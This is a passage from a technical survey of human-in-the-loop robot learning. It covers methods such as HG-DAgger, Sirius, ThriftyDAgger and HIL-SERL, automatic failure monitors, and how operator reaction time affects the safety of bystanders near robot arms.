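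Three operators tested the weighted method on a simulated coffee-making task, using smartphones as motion controllers. After three rounds, it reached 87.5% success and HG-DAgger reached 69.6%. Training on the same amount of human data, collected as complete demonstrations, gave 64.9%. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their weighting to the data collected for HG-DAgger, success rose to 85.6%, so most of the gain came from how the training used the data. On a second task, threading a rod through a ring, keeping the policy's actions without reweighting them gave 74.7%, about the same as HG-DAgger, while the weighted method reached 87.3%. These figures are for the best checkpoint of each training run, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use.

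Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robot Learning on the Job*, divides the data more finely. It sets a target share for each class of data and weights each sample by the target share divided by the actual share. Takeovers always make up half of the training mix, demonstrations keep their natural share, and the last 15 actions before a takeover get no weight at all. With invented but plausible shares, the weights would be:

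| Class of data | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Policy in control, no takeover imminent | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Last 15 actions before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier method in simulation and 27% higher on a real arm that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. The real-arm figures come from 32 attempts per task with a single training run. In simulation, performance peaked when takeovers made up half of the training mix. A smaller share underused the takeovers, and a larger one probably made the data too uniform.

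They also had to decide which episodes to delete when storage filled up. The best rule was to delete those with the fewest takeovers first, so keeping only clean, successful runs would discard the more useful data. With 500 of more than 3,000 episodes left, the policy did at least as well as with all of them.

But a policy that trains only on rescues can forget the ordinary task. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) let a vision-language-action model fail at ten families of simulated household tasks, restored the simulator to moments around each failure and had a person take over from there. It then compared policies given equal amounts of further training. Cloning the rescues raised the rate of recovery from new failures by 29.4 percentage points compared with further training on the old demonstrations. However, it lowered success from normal starting positions by 30.0 points compared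 with the original model. Mixing the old demonstrations back in reduced that loss to 16.5 points but led to somewhat fewer recoveries. Under a stricter time limit, mixing hardly helped: the loss was 33.2 points without it and 30.9 with it.

One person supplied all the takeovers in that study, and different mixing ratios might do better. Anyone who retrains a robot on takeovers should still test it from ordinary starts as well as from failures. Li and colleagues also tried a method that learned from both the failed episodes and the rescues. It scored 1.5 points higher than cloning the rescues, which is too small a gain to establish a benefit. A training method therefore can't be assumed to make use of failure data.

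According to their log, the person spent 14 hours at the controls to produce 2,400 usable rescues. About 11% of attempts failed, and after a failure the simulator let the person try again from the same moment.

### The seconds around a handover

Sirius ignores the last 15 robot actions before a takeover because Liu and colleagues estimated that their operator needed about two seconds, or roughly 15 actions, to respond to a mistake. A policy that imitated those actions would learn to make the mistake. In their tests, treating these actions like any other robot data lowered performance.

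The right length of this window depends on the operator and the task. A window that is too short leaves errors in the training data, while one that is too long discards good actions. Two seconds is also a long time for anyone standing nearby, since an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels a metre in that time.

The first moments of a takeover can also be poor examples. The operator may jerk the arm away from an obstacle, and a policy that copies the jerk may repeat it when there is no emergency. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) lets the engineer mark the opening part of a takeover as undesirable, so that the policy learns to avoid reaching those states.

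Switching control from the policy to the operator can also endanger a person who is holding the same cup as the robot. If the operator's hand is open while the robot's is closed, a controller that copied the operator's hand pose directly would snap the robot's fingers open at takeover. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a set-up that prevents this. The operator steers the arm with a SpaceMouse (a knob that moves and twists in all directions), controls the fingers with a sensor glove and takes over with a foot pedal. The first command after takeover equals the robot hand's current pose, and later commands add only the glove's movement since then. The pedal also labels every time step as autonomous or human-controlled, so nobody has to mark the takeovers afterwards.

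### What it means when the operator does nothing

A policy that learns only from rescues may not learn to avoid needing them, as Spencer and colleagues show with a small counterexample. In kitchen terms, suppose the arm can pass a glass on the left or on the right, and whenever it goes left, it ends up in a bad position and the operator rescues it. HG-DAgger stores the rescue, so the policy learns to recover from the bad position, but the rescue data doesn't teach it to go right in the first place. The policy can therefore imitate the operator perfectly and still need a rescue every time. The initial demonstrations may teach it to go right, but only if they happen to cover that choice.

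Expert Intervention Learning therefore treats the operator's inaction as information. It learns a cost Q for each action a in each situation s and trains that cost to satisfy three conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B if the operator let the action pass
- Q(s, a) > B if the action came shortly before a takeover
- Q(s, operator's action) < Q(s, any other action) during a takeover

B is an arbitrary boundary between good enough and bad, set to zero in the experiments. The policy chooses the action with the lowest cost. This method uses the moments before a takeover, which Sirius discards, as examples of what to avoid.

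Spencer and colleagues tested Expert Intervention Learning on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner. The car stopped colliding after 311 samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving, while a cloned policy still collided after 1,680 samples. HG-DAgger needed only 223 samples of expert control and half as much driving in total, but its final policy weaved. Its jerkiness was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. In this test, counting the expert's inaction as approval made the driving smoother but did not make the car safe sooner.

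By their analysis, the first two conditions alone are enough to learn from, so a record of when somebody pressed the emergency stop can train a policy without any demonstrations. A bystander who can reach a stop button could supply this failure data without knowing how to drive the robot.

The method depends heavily on consistent operators. In simulation, an operator who stepped in too readily used up effort and kept the policy from encountering varied situations, while one who rarely stepped in gave it too little to learn from. When the simulated expert judged similar-looking scenes differently, performance stopped improving early. HG-DAgger had the same problem.

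There is also a more basic objection, which Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) raise in *Old Experience, New Lessons*. An action that nobody interrupted may still be a poor one, so both intervention-weighted regression and Sirius risk teaching the policy its own bad habits. They propose going back over old recordings with newer policies, which have learned from more corrections:

1. Later versions of the policy each propose an action for the old situation.
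2. If the versions agree closely enough, the newest proposal becomes the new label. If they disagree, the method leaves that moment out.
3. Training then favours any action that lies no further from the new label than the robot's old action did. This allows for a label that is roughly right but not exact.

On a real tomato-picking task, this approach succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a version that learned from the corrections alone with the same human feedback. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement test can miss errors, because successive versions can share them.

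The objection matters even more for bystanders than for tomatoes, because operators watch the task and may not look at the people around it. Suppose the arm clears a plate and passes two centimetres from a guest's sleeve. If the operator does not react, Expert Intervention Learning marks the movement as good enough, and the weighted methods train the policy to repeat it. One remedy would be to check the logged distances to people during autonomous operation and not count movements as approved where the arm came too close.

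### Teaching the robot to back up and try again

People who demonstrate a task rarely show how to undo a mistake. For *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of DROID, a large public robot dataset, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes. Ordinary takeovers add few recoveries because operators tend to continue the task from wherever the robot left it. In a simulated assembly task, takeovers contained three to ten times as much forward progress as recovery.

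*RaC* requires operators to bring the robot back to a situation covered by the demonstrations before completing the current step. The episode ends once they finish that step. If the kitchen arm has wedged a plate against the tray, the operator lifts the plate clear and moves it back above the table before lowering it correctly. A heat map on the screen shows where the gripper spent its time in the demonstrations, so the operator can see where to move it.

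Going back to retry a step is usually easier to learn than getting the step right, because many positions work as a starting point and only a few count as success. Being able to go back also gives the policy more attempts. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always recover, its chance of success within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

Using *RaC*, Hu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on five hours of data, and it hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials. They compare this with an earlier system that reached 75% after about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two systems used different robots and policies, so the hours are only roughly comparable. On their own robot, *RaC* needed at most half as much data as training on complete demonstrations, and it also outperformed HG-DAgger.

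Like DAgger's guarantee, the calculation for retries holds only for mistakes that the robot or a person can undo. Retries also lengthen the episode, so people spend more time near a moving arm. But a robot that never learned to back off may keep pushing, which is much more dangerous than backing off if someone's finger is in the way. In one simulated run of a policy trained only on complete demonstrations, the arms kept applying excessive force until the part went in.

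Ending the episode after a takeover improved learning in simulation, because later steps of the task then contained only situations the policy had reached by itself. But this rule suits a laboratory better than a home. A user wants the table cleared even if the operator had to help, and every episode that ends early requires another reset. Sirius lets the robot continue after a takeover, so the human and robot finish the job together while collecting data.

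### Steering, pushing and explaining

All the methods so far depend on teleoperation, and the device limits what an operator can correct. Hu and colleagues found a SpaceMouse or a smartphone hard to learn and awkward for movements that turn the wrist, so they used virtual-reality controllers with a clutch. While the operator holds a button, the gripper copies their hand's movement from its own current position. They don't have to match their hand to the gripper's position first, which saves time when something is about to fall. An operator in another room is also out of the arm's reach, but sees only what the cameras show.

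Someone beside the arm can instead push it where it should go. People push only roughly in the right direction, so successful methods, according to Spencer and colleagues, treat such corrections as noisy evidence of what the person wants. An arm carrying a cup might choose its path by minimising a weighted sum of features, such as the length of the path and the height of the cup above the table. If someone presses the arm down, the learner increases the weight on height, and the arm carries the next cup lower as well. But the same push may also have moved the cup closer to a guest, and the push alone doesn't establish which change the person intended.

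Pushing also requires contact, which conflicts with some of the protections described earlier. Speed and separation monitoring would stop the arm before the person's hand reached it, so the robot has to limit its force instead or enter a hand-guiding mode. With the earlier 10 N clip, a person could easily move the gripper aside but could still trap a finger between two links of the arm. While pushing, the user becomes an operator and is exposed to the same hazards as a bystander. The robot also has to distinguish corrections from accidents. Otherwise, if a child bumps into the arm, the system could record the bump as a correction and train the policy on it.

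Speech lets people correct a robot from a distance and explain why, but it doesn't specify a movement. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ways of turning speech into movements. Yell At Your Robot trains a high-level policy whose language outputs direct a low-level one. OLAF uses a vision-language model to replace the robot's actions before a takeover with better ones. In *OOPSIERECOVER*'s tests, a re-implementation of OLAF generally did worse than simply training on the takeovers, because the model's replacement actions were often inaccurate.

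OOPSIERECOVER combines a takeover with an explanation such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model uses both to write a small program with two main parts. A gate specifies when the rule applies, for example only while the mug is near the plate, and a cost measures how badly the robot is breaking the rule. The system checks the program against the recording. The cost must be higher before the takeover than during it, and the program must raise an alarm at least once before the person steps in. If either check fails, the model revises the program.

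The alarm threshold is the lowest score the program gave just before any takeover while its gate was open. This is more cautious than using an average, as HG-DAgger does, which can miss takeovers that the operator thought necessary. When the alarm goes off, the robot's vision-language-action model proposes several short movements. The system predicts where each would move the relevant objects and runs the one with the lowest cost. The model never changes, so it can't lose its old skills as the fine-tuned policies in *FailPoint-X* did.

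On a simulated coffee-mug task, this method reached 84% success after eight corrections, while fine-tuning on a larger number of takeovers reached only 28%. On three real tasks, with three to six corrections each, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. Bahety and colleagues then used a single correction to teach the robot to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle, and steered it towards the handle in ten new scenes. It avoided the handle every time, although ten successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

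A rule that carries over to new scenes would help protect people, since an operator could explain just once that the arm must stay away from hands. But the program does not represent contact force, and it works only if the cameras locate the hand correctly. It also chooses the least bad of the available movements, so if all of them would hit the hand, the arm still carries one out unless a separate shield stops it.

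## Deciding who calls for a takeover, and whether it comes in time

Most of the takeovers described so far began when someone watching the robot noticed a problem. This requires one person for every running robot. A robot can instead call for help when it reaches an unfamiliar or risky situation, or a separate monitor can check for signs that it is about to fail. The choice affects both labour costs and how long a robot arm can keep doing the wrong thing beside someone before anyone steps in.

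### When people step in

A simple theory is that people take over when they expect the robot to do much worse than they would. MILE, a model from the USC RASC robotics centre at the University of Southern California, is based on this idea. It assumes that the operator imagines the robot's next move, compares it with their own and steps in if the difference outweighs the effort of taking over. An operator would therefore be more likely to stop an arm rushing towards a full glass than an empty one. In a study with ten participants, MILE predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier takeovers.

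Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found a different pattern. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 time steps. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task, with a value function V that scores how close a situation is to success. By this yardstick, the robot's chosen action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What differed was the recent trend:

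progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

People tended to take over after this number had been flat or negative for a while, and the pattern held for all eight participants. But stalled progress was a weak predictor: a rule based on it caught 61% of the takeovers in held-out test data, and only 17.5% of its predictions were right. A rule based on the quality of single actions did worse, catching 45% of takeovers with 11% of its predictions right. The protocol may have contributed to the pattern, since participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, and the simulation contained no people for the arm to hit.

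If people in kitchens do wait for a robot's progress to stall before taking over, bystanders are at risk. A stall takes several time steps to show, and an arm that knocks someone's wrist on its way to the tray may never stall.

The corrections were often poor. Reaching the goal took on average 3.16 times as many steps after a participant's corrective action as after the reference policy's action in the same situation, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeover segments left the arm further from the goal than before. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Methods that clone takeovers, such as HG-DAgger, treat all of these actions as correct. However, these comparisons measure only speed towards the goal, so an operator who took a wide detour to avoid somebody's elbow would also score badly.

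Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore built a reinforcement-learning method, also called Q-OIL, that uses takeovers as hints. It adds a small bonus to the reward at every time step under human control, which encourages the policy to try what the person did. The difficulty is that a value function passes rewards backwards in time. A bonus for being rescued would make the situations that led to the rescue look attractive. Q-OIL avoids this with two value functions:

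- Q_task(s, a) learns from reward + γ × Q_task(next step)
- Q_optimistic(s, a) learns from reward + bonus + γ × Q_task(next step)

Here γ discounts later rewards. The policy follows the optimistic function, but that function estimates future rewards using the one without bonuses, so the bonus applies only to the takeover steps. On a real robot arm, Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than those of earlier methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

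How readily people step in also depends on how well the robot has performed. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 60 participants each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants corrected the arm by pushing it. They believed it was learning from them, but it followed a script that would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of the trials.

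| | Weak robot (25%) | Strong robot (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections that people missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Good attempts that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust a good robot too much. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. Participants also waited longer to correct the weak robot. When the robots moved directly to their targets, participants stepped in with about 5% of the path left for the weak robot and 14% for the strong one. Making the motion more legible, by exaggerating it so that the goal is obvious early, had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary. A robot that has just started learning is weak, so supervision in this study was slowest and least complete in the condition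 most like early training.

The miss rates also matter for methods such as Expert Intervention Learning, which treat an operator's inaction as approval. With the weak robot, 48 of the 64 attempts were heading for failure. People let about five of those continue, along with nearly all of the 16 good attempts, so roughly a quarter of the attempts they left alone were failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the strong robot. By this calculation, inaction is a much less reliable sign of approval when the robot is weak. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the strong one, and advise more caution about inaction with a strong robot, but those figures are incompatible with their own miss rates.

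### Letting the robot ask

An early automatic gate appears in *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer. Like HG-DAgger, it trains an ensemble of networks and treats their disagreement as doubt. *CubeDAgger* (2025) sets out the rule, which lets the policy act only if it passes two tests:

- the policy's action is close enough to the operator's
- the networks' proposals are close enough to one another

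The gate limits what a bad policy can do, but the operator must stay at the controls because the first test needs an action from them at every time step.

SafeDAgger, another early method, removes that requirement by predicting how far the policy's action would be from the operator's, but control can pass back and forth often. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) made the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for requesting a takeover, so each takeover lasts longer. This cut the number of switches by about 60%, both in simulation and on a real robot handling fabric.

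A predicted gap between two actions is a poor measure of danger, though. A large gap may not matter while the gripper moves through empty space, and a small one may ruin a grasp. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues replaced it with two tests. The robot calls the operator if either number is above its threshold:

- novelty = variance of the ensemble's proposed actions, averaged over their components
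- risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q is a learned estimate of the chance that the policy will reach its goal, discounted for the time it will take. The risk test covers familiar situations where a small error can cause failure. In one of the researchers' examples, bringing a fork to a person's mouth, the networks' outputs may all agree and the movement may still go wrong. The operator keeps control until the policy's action would be close to their own and the risk is below the median of its past values.

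The thresholds depend on a budget α, the share of time steps on which the operator is willing to be called. If α is 1%, each test's threshold is the 99th percentile of that test's scores across all the states the policy has visited, so 1% of those states score above it. Because each test has its own 1%, the two together can call the operator on close to 2% of steps. In a simulated task of threading a ring onto a peg, the two tests triggered on 1.15% and 0.79% of steps.

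With this budget, the final policy completed the task without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Removing either test reduced this to 49. The operator took over less often than with HG-DAgger (0.88 times per episode against 1.49) but supplied more than twice as many actions, because each takeover lasted longer.

The budget is the weak point for bystanders because it ties the number of calls to the operator's free time, regardless of how dangerous the robot is. If the arm is in trouble on 5% of time steps and the budget is 1%, most of the trouble goes unreported. Hoque and colleagues suggest that α might be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. That may suit an empty warehouse, but someone who walks into a kitchen at night needs at least as much protection as during the day.

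The risk score is also a poor measure of injury risk, because it depends only on whether and how soon the policy reaches its goal. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state 100 steps from the goal has a Q of at most 0.37, so its risk score is at least 0.63 even if the policy never fails.

A robot that calls for help may also have to wait for it. In a second study, ten participants looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, against 5.1 when participants gave up the game and watched all three robots themselves. But a robot that needed help while the participant was busy stood idle, for 26 time steps on average. Such a wait is acceptable only if the robot can safely stop where it is.

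### Monitors that predict failure

A monitor can also look ahead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, describe Sirius-Fleet, which extends Sirius to many tasks. Its world model is a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show next. The monitor works as follows:

1. From the recent images, the world model predicts several possible continuations in a compressed form.
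2. A classifier scores how much they resemble the moments just before earlier takeovers.
3. A second test measures how far they are from familiar situations.
4. If either score is too high, the system alerts a person, who watches and decides whether to take over.

The familiarity test becomes less strict as the robot improves. On the researchers' fitted curve, about 22% of states count as unfamiliar when the operator does all the work, and about 5.5% when the robot does all of it. Over three rounds on ten real tasks, the policy's success rate without human help rose from 25% to 71.5%. With a person on call, the success rate in the last round was 96.3%.

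Sirius-Fleet's failure classifier can in principle learn about people, because its examples of danger come from the operators. If they took over whenever a hand came near the gripper, the classifier could learn to raise an alarm at approaching hands, but it would learn only about the objects being handled if the operators watched nothing else. The tests involved objects such as cups, bowls and books, and Liu and colleagues say the system best suits slow tasks in which teleoperation can easily correct an anomaly.

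ARMADA's monitor, FLOAT (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), needs no examples of failure. It compares the episode so far with every recorded demonstration, using optimal transport to find the way of matching the two sequences of images that gives the smallest total difference. If even the closest demonstration differs too much, an alarm goes off. The arm then moves back to an earlier point in the episode, a person puts the scene back as it was, and the operator takes over from there.

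After two rounds of retraining on four real tasks, ARMADA's takeover rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but ARMADA started from a higher rate because its rewinding required more human control at first. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% for FLOAT, calculated by averaging the percentage of failed episodes and the percentage of successful episodes it classified correctly. Its accuracy was 80% in a separate comparison on hanging up a mug, where it missed about 22% of the failures and raised a false alarm in about 18% of the successful episodes.

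FLOAT can also be late, because it reacts only once the episode has visibly departed from the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues show one case in which it missed an early failure for several time steps, and another in which it raised a false alarm because the robot took unusually long over a successful grasp. Rewinding is also hazardous, because the arm retraces its path just as somebody may be walking up to restore the scene, so it needs the same speed and force limits as during the task. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lateness by predicting the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

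UniIntervene goes further and gives most of the recoveries to a model. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, estimate a value V between 0 and 1 for how far the task has come, and compare its recent growth with an expected rate ε:

risk = (1 − V) × sum of (ε − change in V) over the last few steps

Older steps count for less. When the risk is high enough, the system looks up a similar past takeover, retrieves a good situation that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the arm towards one like it. Deng and colleagues added this to HIL-SERL on five real tasks. The share of time steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

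The factor (1 − V) makes the system less sensitive near the end of a task. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the arm makes no progress for ten steps. Ignoring the discount, the risk is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if the arm stalls at V = 0.3, but only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 at V = 0.95. An arm that has almost put the last plate in the tray would therefore get a low risk score even if somebody's finger were under the plate. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that people remain important for failures that are rare, unsafe or unlike anything in training, so the operator still has to handle the unusual rescues while the model takes over the routine ones.

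### What a miss and a false alarm cost

Monitors usually come with accuracy figures, but an accurate alarm can still be useless if nobody can do anything about the failure, or if needless stops do more harm than the failures. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in simulation. They saved the simulator and policy states throughout 1,562 episodes, then restarted from those points more than 128,000 times to see what would have happened.

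In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a point from which the policy had at least a 50% chance of success if it carried on. Allowing the arm a scripted retreat before it tried again raised this number to 34. In the other 32 failures, even a perfectly timed alarm would not have given the robot a 50% chance of finishing that attempt. A human operator might have completed some of these attempts, but the study did not include one.

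If the only response is to stop and start the episode again, the highest false-alarm rate worth paying for is

(failures ÷ successes) × (saving per failure × share of failures caught) ÷ cost of a false alarm

Suppose one episode in ten fails, stopping a failure early saves as much time as 0.3 resets, and a needless stop wastes as much time as 1.3 resets because the robot has to repeat its work. Even a monitor that catches every failure then saves time overall only if its false-alarm rate is below (1/9) × 0.3 ÷ 1.3 = 2.6%. Using their own values for these savings and losses, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated a limit of 2.0–3.3% for such a monitor, and none of the real monitors they tested was worth using by this measure.

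These estimates include time and resets but not injuries, which change the answer. If one episode in 1,000 would end in dangerous contact, and a monitor catches 90% of those with a false-alarm rate of 5%, then over 10,000 episodes it would prevent nine injuries and raise about 500 false alarms. Stopping is worth it if an injury is more than about 55 times as bad as a wasted reset, which it surely is. But an operator who answers about 55 needless calls for each real one may begin to ignore them, so it would be better for the alarm to stop the arm automatically and then call the operator.

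The gates differ in what their errors cost, and none of the automatic ones has a signal designed to detect danger to people:

| Gate | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Does it respond to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (HG-DAgger) | The arm carries on, and some methods learn that this was fine | A needless correction | Yes, if the operator is looking at them |
| ThriftyDAgger | The failure runs its course with nobody watching | An interruption, while other robots may have to wait | Only if their presence makes the scene unfamiliar |
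| Sirius-Fleet | The same | The operator looks up and does nothing | Possibly, if past takeovers were about people |
| ARMADA | The failure runs on, and someone may have to repair the scene | The arm rewinds an attempt that would have worked | Only if they make the images differ from the demonstrations |
| UniIntervene | The robot keeps trying without progress until a person notices | The recovery model moves the arm needlessly | Only if they hold up the task |

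The best moment for learning may also differ from the safest one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, note that an early takeover uses the expert's time on movements the policy already does well, while a late one may miss part of what the policy needs to learn. After each takeover, their system lowers its alarm threshold if the expert began by undoing the robot's last movement, because the call came too late, and raises it if the expert did what the policy would have done anyway, because the call came too early. In most tests, this produced better policies than the alternatives with the same number of expert actions.

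However, an early takeover has no such drawback for someone standing next to the arm. Suppose the alarm goes off as a guest leans across the table, but the guest has sat down again by the time the expert has control. The expert finishes the movement as the policy would have, so the system learns to wait longer next time.

### Can an operator protect a bystander?

The separation formula gave 0.97 m for an arm whose sensors reacted within 0.1 seconds. If the arm depends on a person who needs one second to notice a problem and press stop, the distance becomes

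S = 1.6 × (1.0 + 0.3) + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.08 + 0.2 = 2.86 m

That distance is more than the width of many kitchens. With the two seconds that the Sirius team estimated for their operator, it would be 4.96 m. Slowing the arm doesn't help much, since even an arm that barely moves and stops instantly would need 1.8 m. At such speeds, the limit on force protects people, whoever is watching.

A remote operator also has to wait for the video to arrive and for the command to travel back. A total delay of 0.3 seconds would bring the one-second figure to about 3.5 m. An operator who is doing something else when the robot calls needs longer still. Hoque and colleagues allow for this in their measure of the burden on the operator:

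burden = number of switches × (delay per switch + actions per takeover)

They count the delay as a burden on the operator. For a bystander, it is time spent near an arm that nobody controls, unless the robot stops when it calls for a takeover. A stop button shortens the delay because a person only has to notice that something is wrong to press it, while taking over also requires working out what to do.

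The Sirius figure doesn't measure emergency reactions. For safety, the slowest reactions matter more than the typical one, and a person has no maximum reaction time comparable to the worst-case delay engineers can specify for a light curtain, since they may be looking at another screen or may have left the room.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the operator reacts only when the bystander has reached the limit. An operator can anticipate, for example by stopping the arm when a child comes through the door, long before the child reaches the table. This works best as a fixed rule, such as stopping whenever anyone comes in, which a door sensor could also apply.

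Anticipation also depends on attention, and neither of the two studies of how people intervene tested attention when failures are rare. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, at least one attempt in four was heading for failure, so participants always had something to look for. Their finding that people missed fewer errors by the better robot may not hold for a robot that almost never fails. If a robot does something dangerous once in 1,000 thirty-second episodes, its operator will see one such event in about eight hours of continuous watching. Observing 30 of them would take about 250 hours, which may be one reason such experiments are scarce. Attention would probably drift over a shift like that, and more so if the operator were relying on a usually reliable monitor to signal when help was needed.

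Kelly and colleagues' warning about experts who cannot react quickly applies to any room where people come within about three metres of a moving robot arm, unless something that reacts faster than a person limits the arm's speed and force.

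## Adding reinforcement learning to human takeovers

An operator's slow reactions also limit what a policy can learn by imitation, because the policy copies late takeovers along with the operator's pace and hesitations. Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve on its operator, because the policy also learns from how each attempt turned out. But the robot then has to try actions that nobody has shown to be safe, and it improves only at what the reward measures.

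### What copying the operator leaves out

Operators are inconsistent about when to step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two people to watch each of 100 videos of robot failures five times and mark when they would take over. Each person's timing varied by more than a third of a second in over half of the cases, and one person's varied by more than 3.3 seconds in 13%. The corrections also vary. Amin and colleagues observe that a takeover disrupts the robot's work, and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections or improve something as subtle as overall speed. The team uses takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find by itself.

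More human data does not always help. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used behavior cloning to train a policy to flip an object in a pan. The policy succeeded 47% of the time when trained on 20 demonstrations and 46% when trained on 200.

An operator may also correct a problem without correcting the earlier mistake that caused it. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a robot picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at a poor angle and later struggles to lock it into place. An operator would probably step in at the machine, so a cloned policy would learn to rescue the insertion. Reinforcement learning can trace the problem back to the grasp, because the value function learns that attempts with such a grasp tend to end badly.

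### HIL-SERL: corrections inside a trial-and-error loop

HIL-SERL, the system that Luo, Xu and colleagues built, showed in 2024 that a real arm could learn precise tasks this way in a few hours. Training runs as follows:

1. The operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. The engineers train a classifier on them, and it gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
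2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The policy runs the arm. The operator takes over when it gets stuck or heads for a situation from which it cannot recover.
4. The system stores the policy's own steps in a second buffer, and the operator's steps in both.
5. Meanwhile, a learning program draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the value function and the policy, and periodically sends the new policy to the robot.

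Because the batches are split equally, human actions keep their influence as the robot's own data pile up. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the other 20,000, the program draws each step in the demonstration buffer ten times as often. The program can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, because it trains the value Q of an action a in a situation s towards

reward + γ × Q(next situation, the policy's next action)

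The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a later success is worth less. The policy therefore learns to finish sooner, even though the classifier gives no reward for speed.

The operator steps in often at first and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and then let it explore alone. They warn against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the value function and can destabilise training, especially early on. Suppose the kitchen arm tips over a cup, and the operator rights it and clears the rest of the table. The learning program passes the final reward of 1 back through the earlier steps, so it starts to assign a high value to tipping over the cup. Avoiding long takeovers can conflict with safety, since an operator pulling the arm away from someone should keep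 control for as long as necessary.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of twelve tasks, including inserting memory cards and assembling furniture, while imitation learning averaged 49.7%. The imitation baseline for ten tasks was HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Takeovers were impractical for flipping an object and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the baseline for those two was plain behavior cloning. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt with two arms took six hours. A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

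Takeovers were essential on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the same learning method had a success rate of 48% at inserting a memory card and 0% at assembling a car dashboard. Without demonstrations or takeovers, it never succeeded on any of the three tasks in this comparison.

The average time per attempt fell from 9.6 seconds with imitation to 5.4 seconds with reinforcement learning. If all of that came from faster movement, an arm that used to move at 0.5 m/s would move at about 0.9 m/s, and the 137 N impact in the earlier collision example would rise to about 247 N. Some of the gain probably came from fewer pauses and fumbles, but the reward doesn't distinguish these from faster movement. The clipped impedance control described earlier limits how hard the arm can push in contact tasks, but in the two dynamic tasks the policy commanded forces directly.

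People interfered with these robots during testing only to check whether they would persist with the task. When someone forced the gripper open, the policy grasped the object again and continued. Grasping again is useful if the object has slipped, but not if the person opened the gripper to free a sleeve. The policy can't learn the difference from the classifier, because the classifier's negative examples show unfinished tasks and don't include people in trouble.

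### What later comparisons found

Other groups' comparisons of HIL-SERL with imitation have given mixed results. In a simulated task of arranging boxes, Zhang and colleagues found it ahead of the imitation method Sirius, with about 27% success against 19%. It fell behind imitation in a comparison on a real robot. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, trained four methods on five tasks with a real arm, starting each from the same 20 demonstrations. These are the success rates of three of them over 60 unassisted trials per task:

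| Task | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 16.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 1.7% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 6.7% | 38.3% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 0% | 5.0% | 91.7% |
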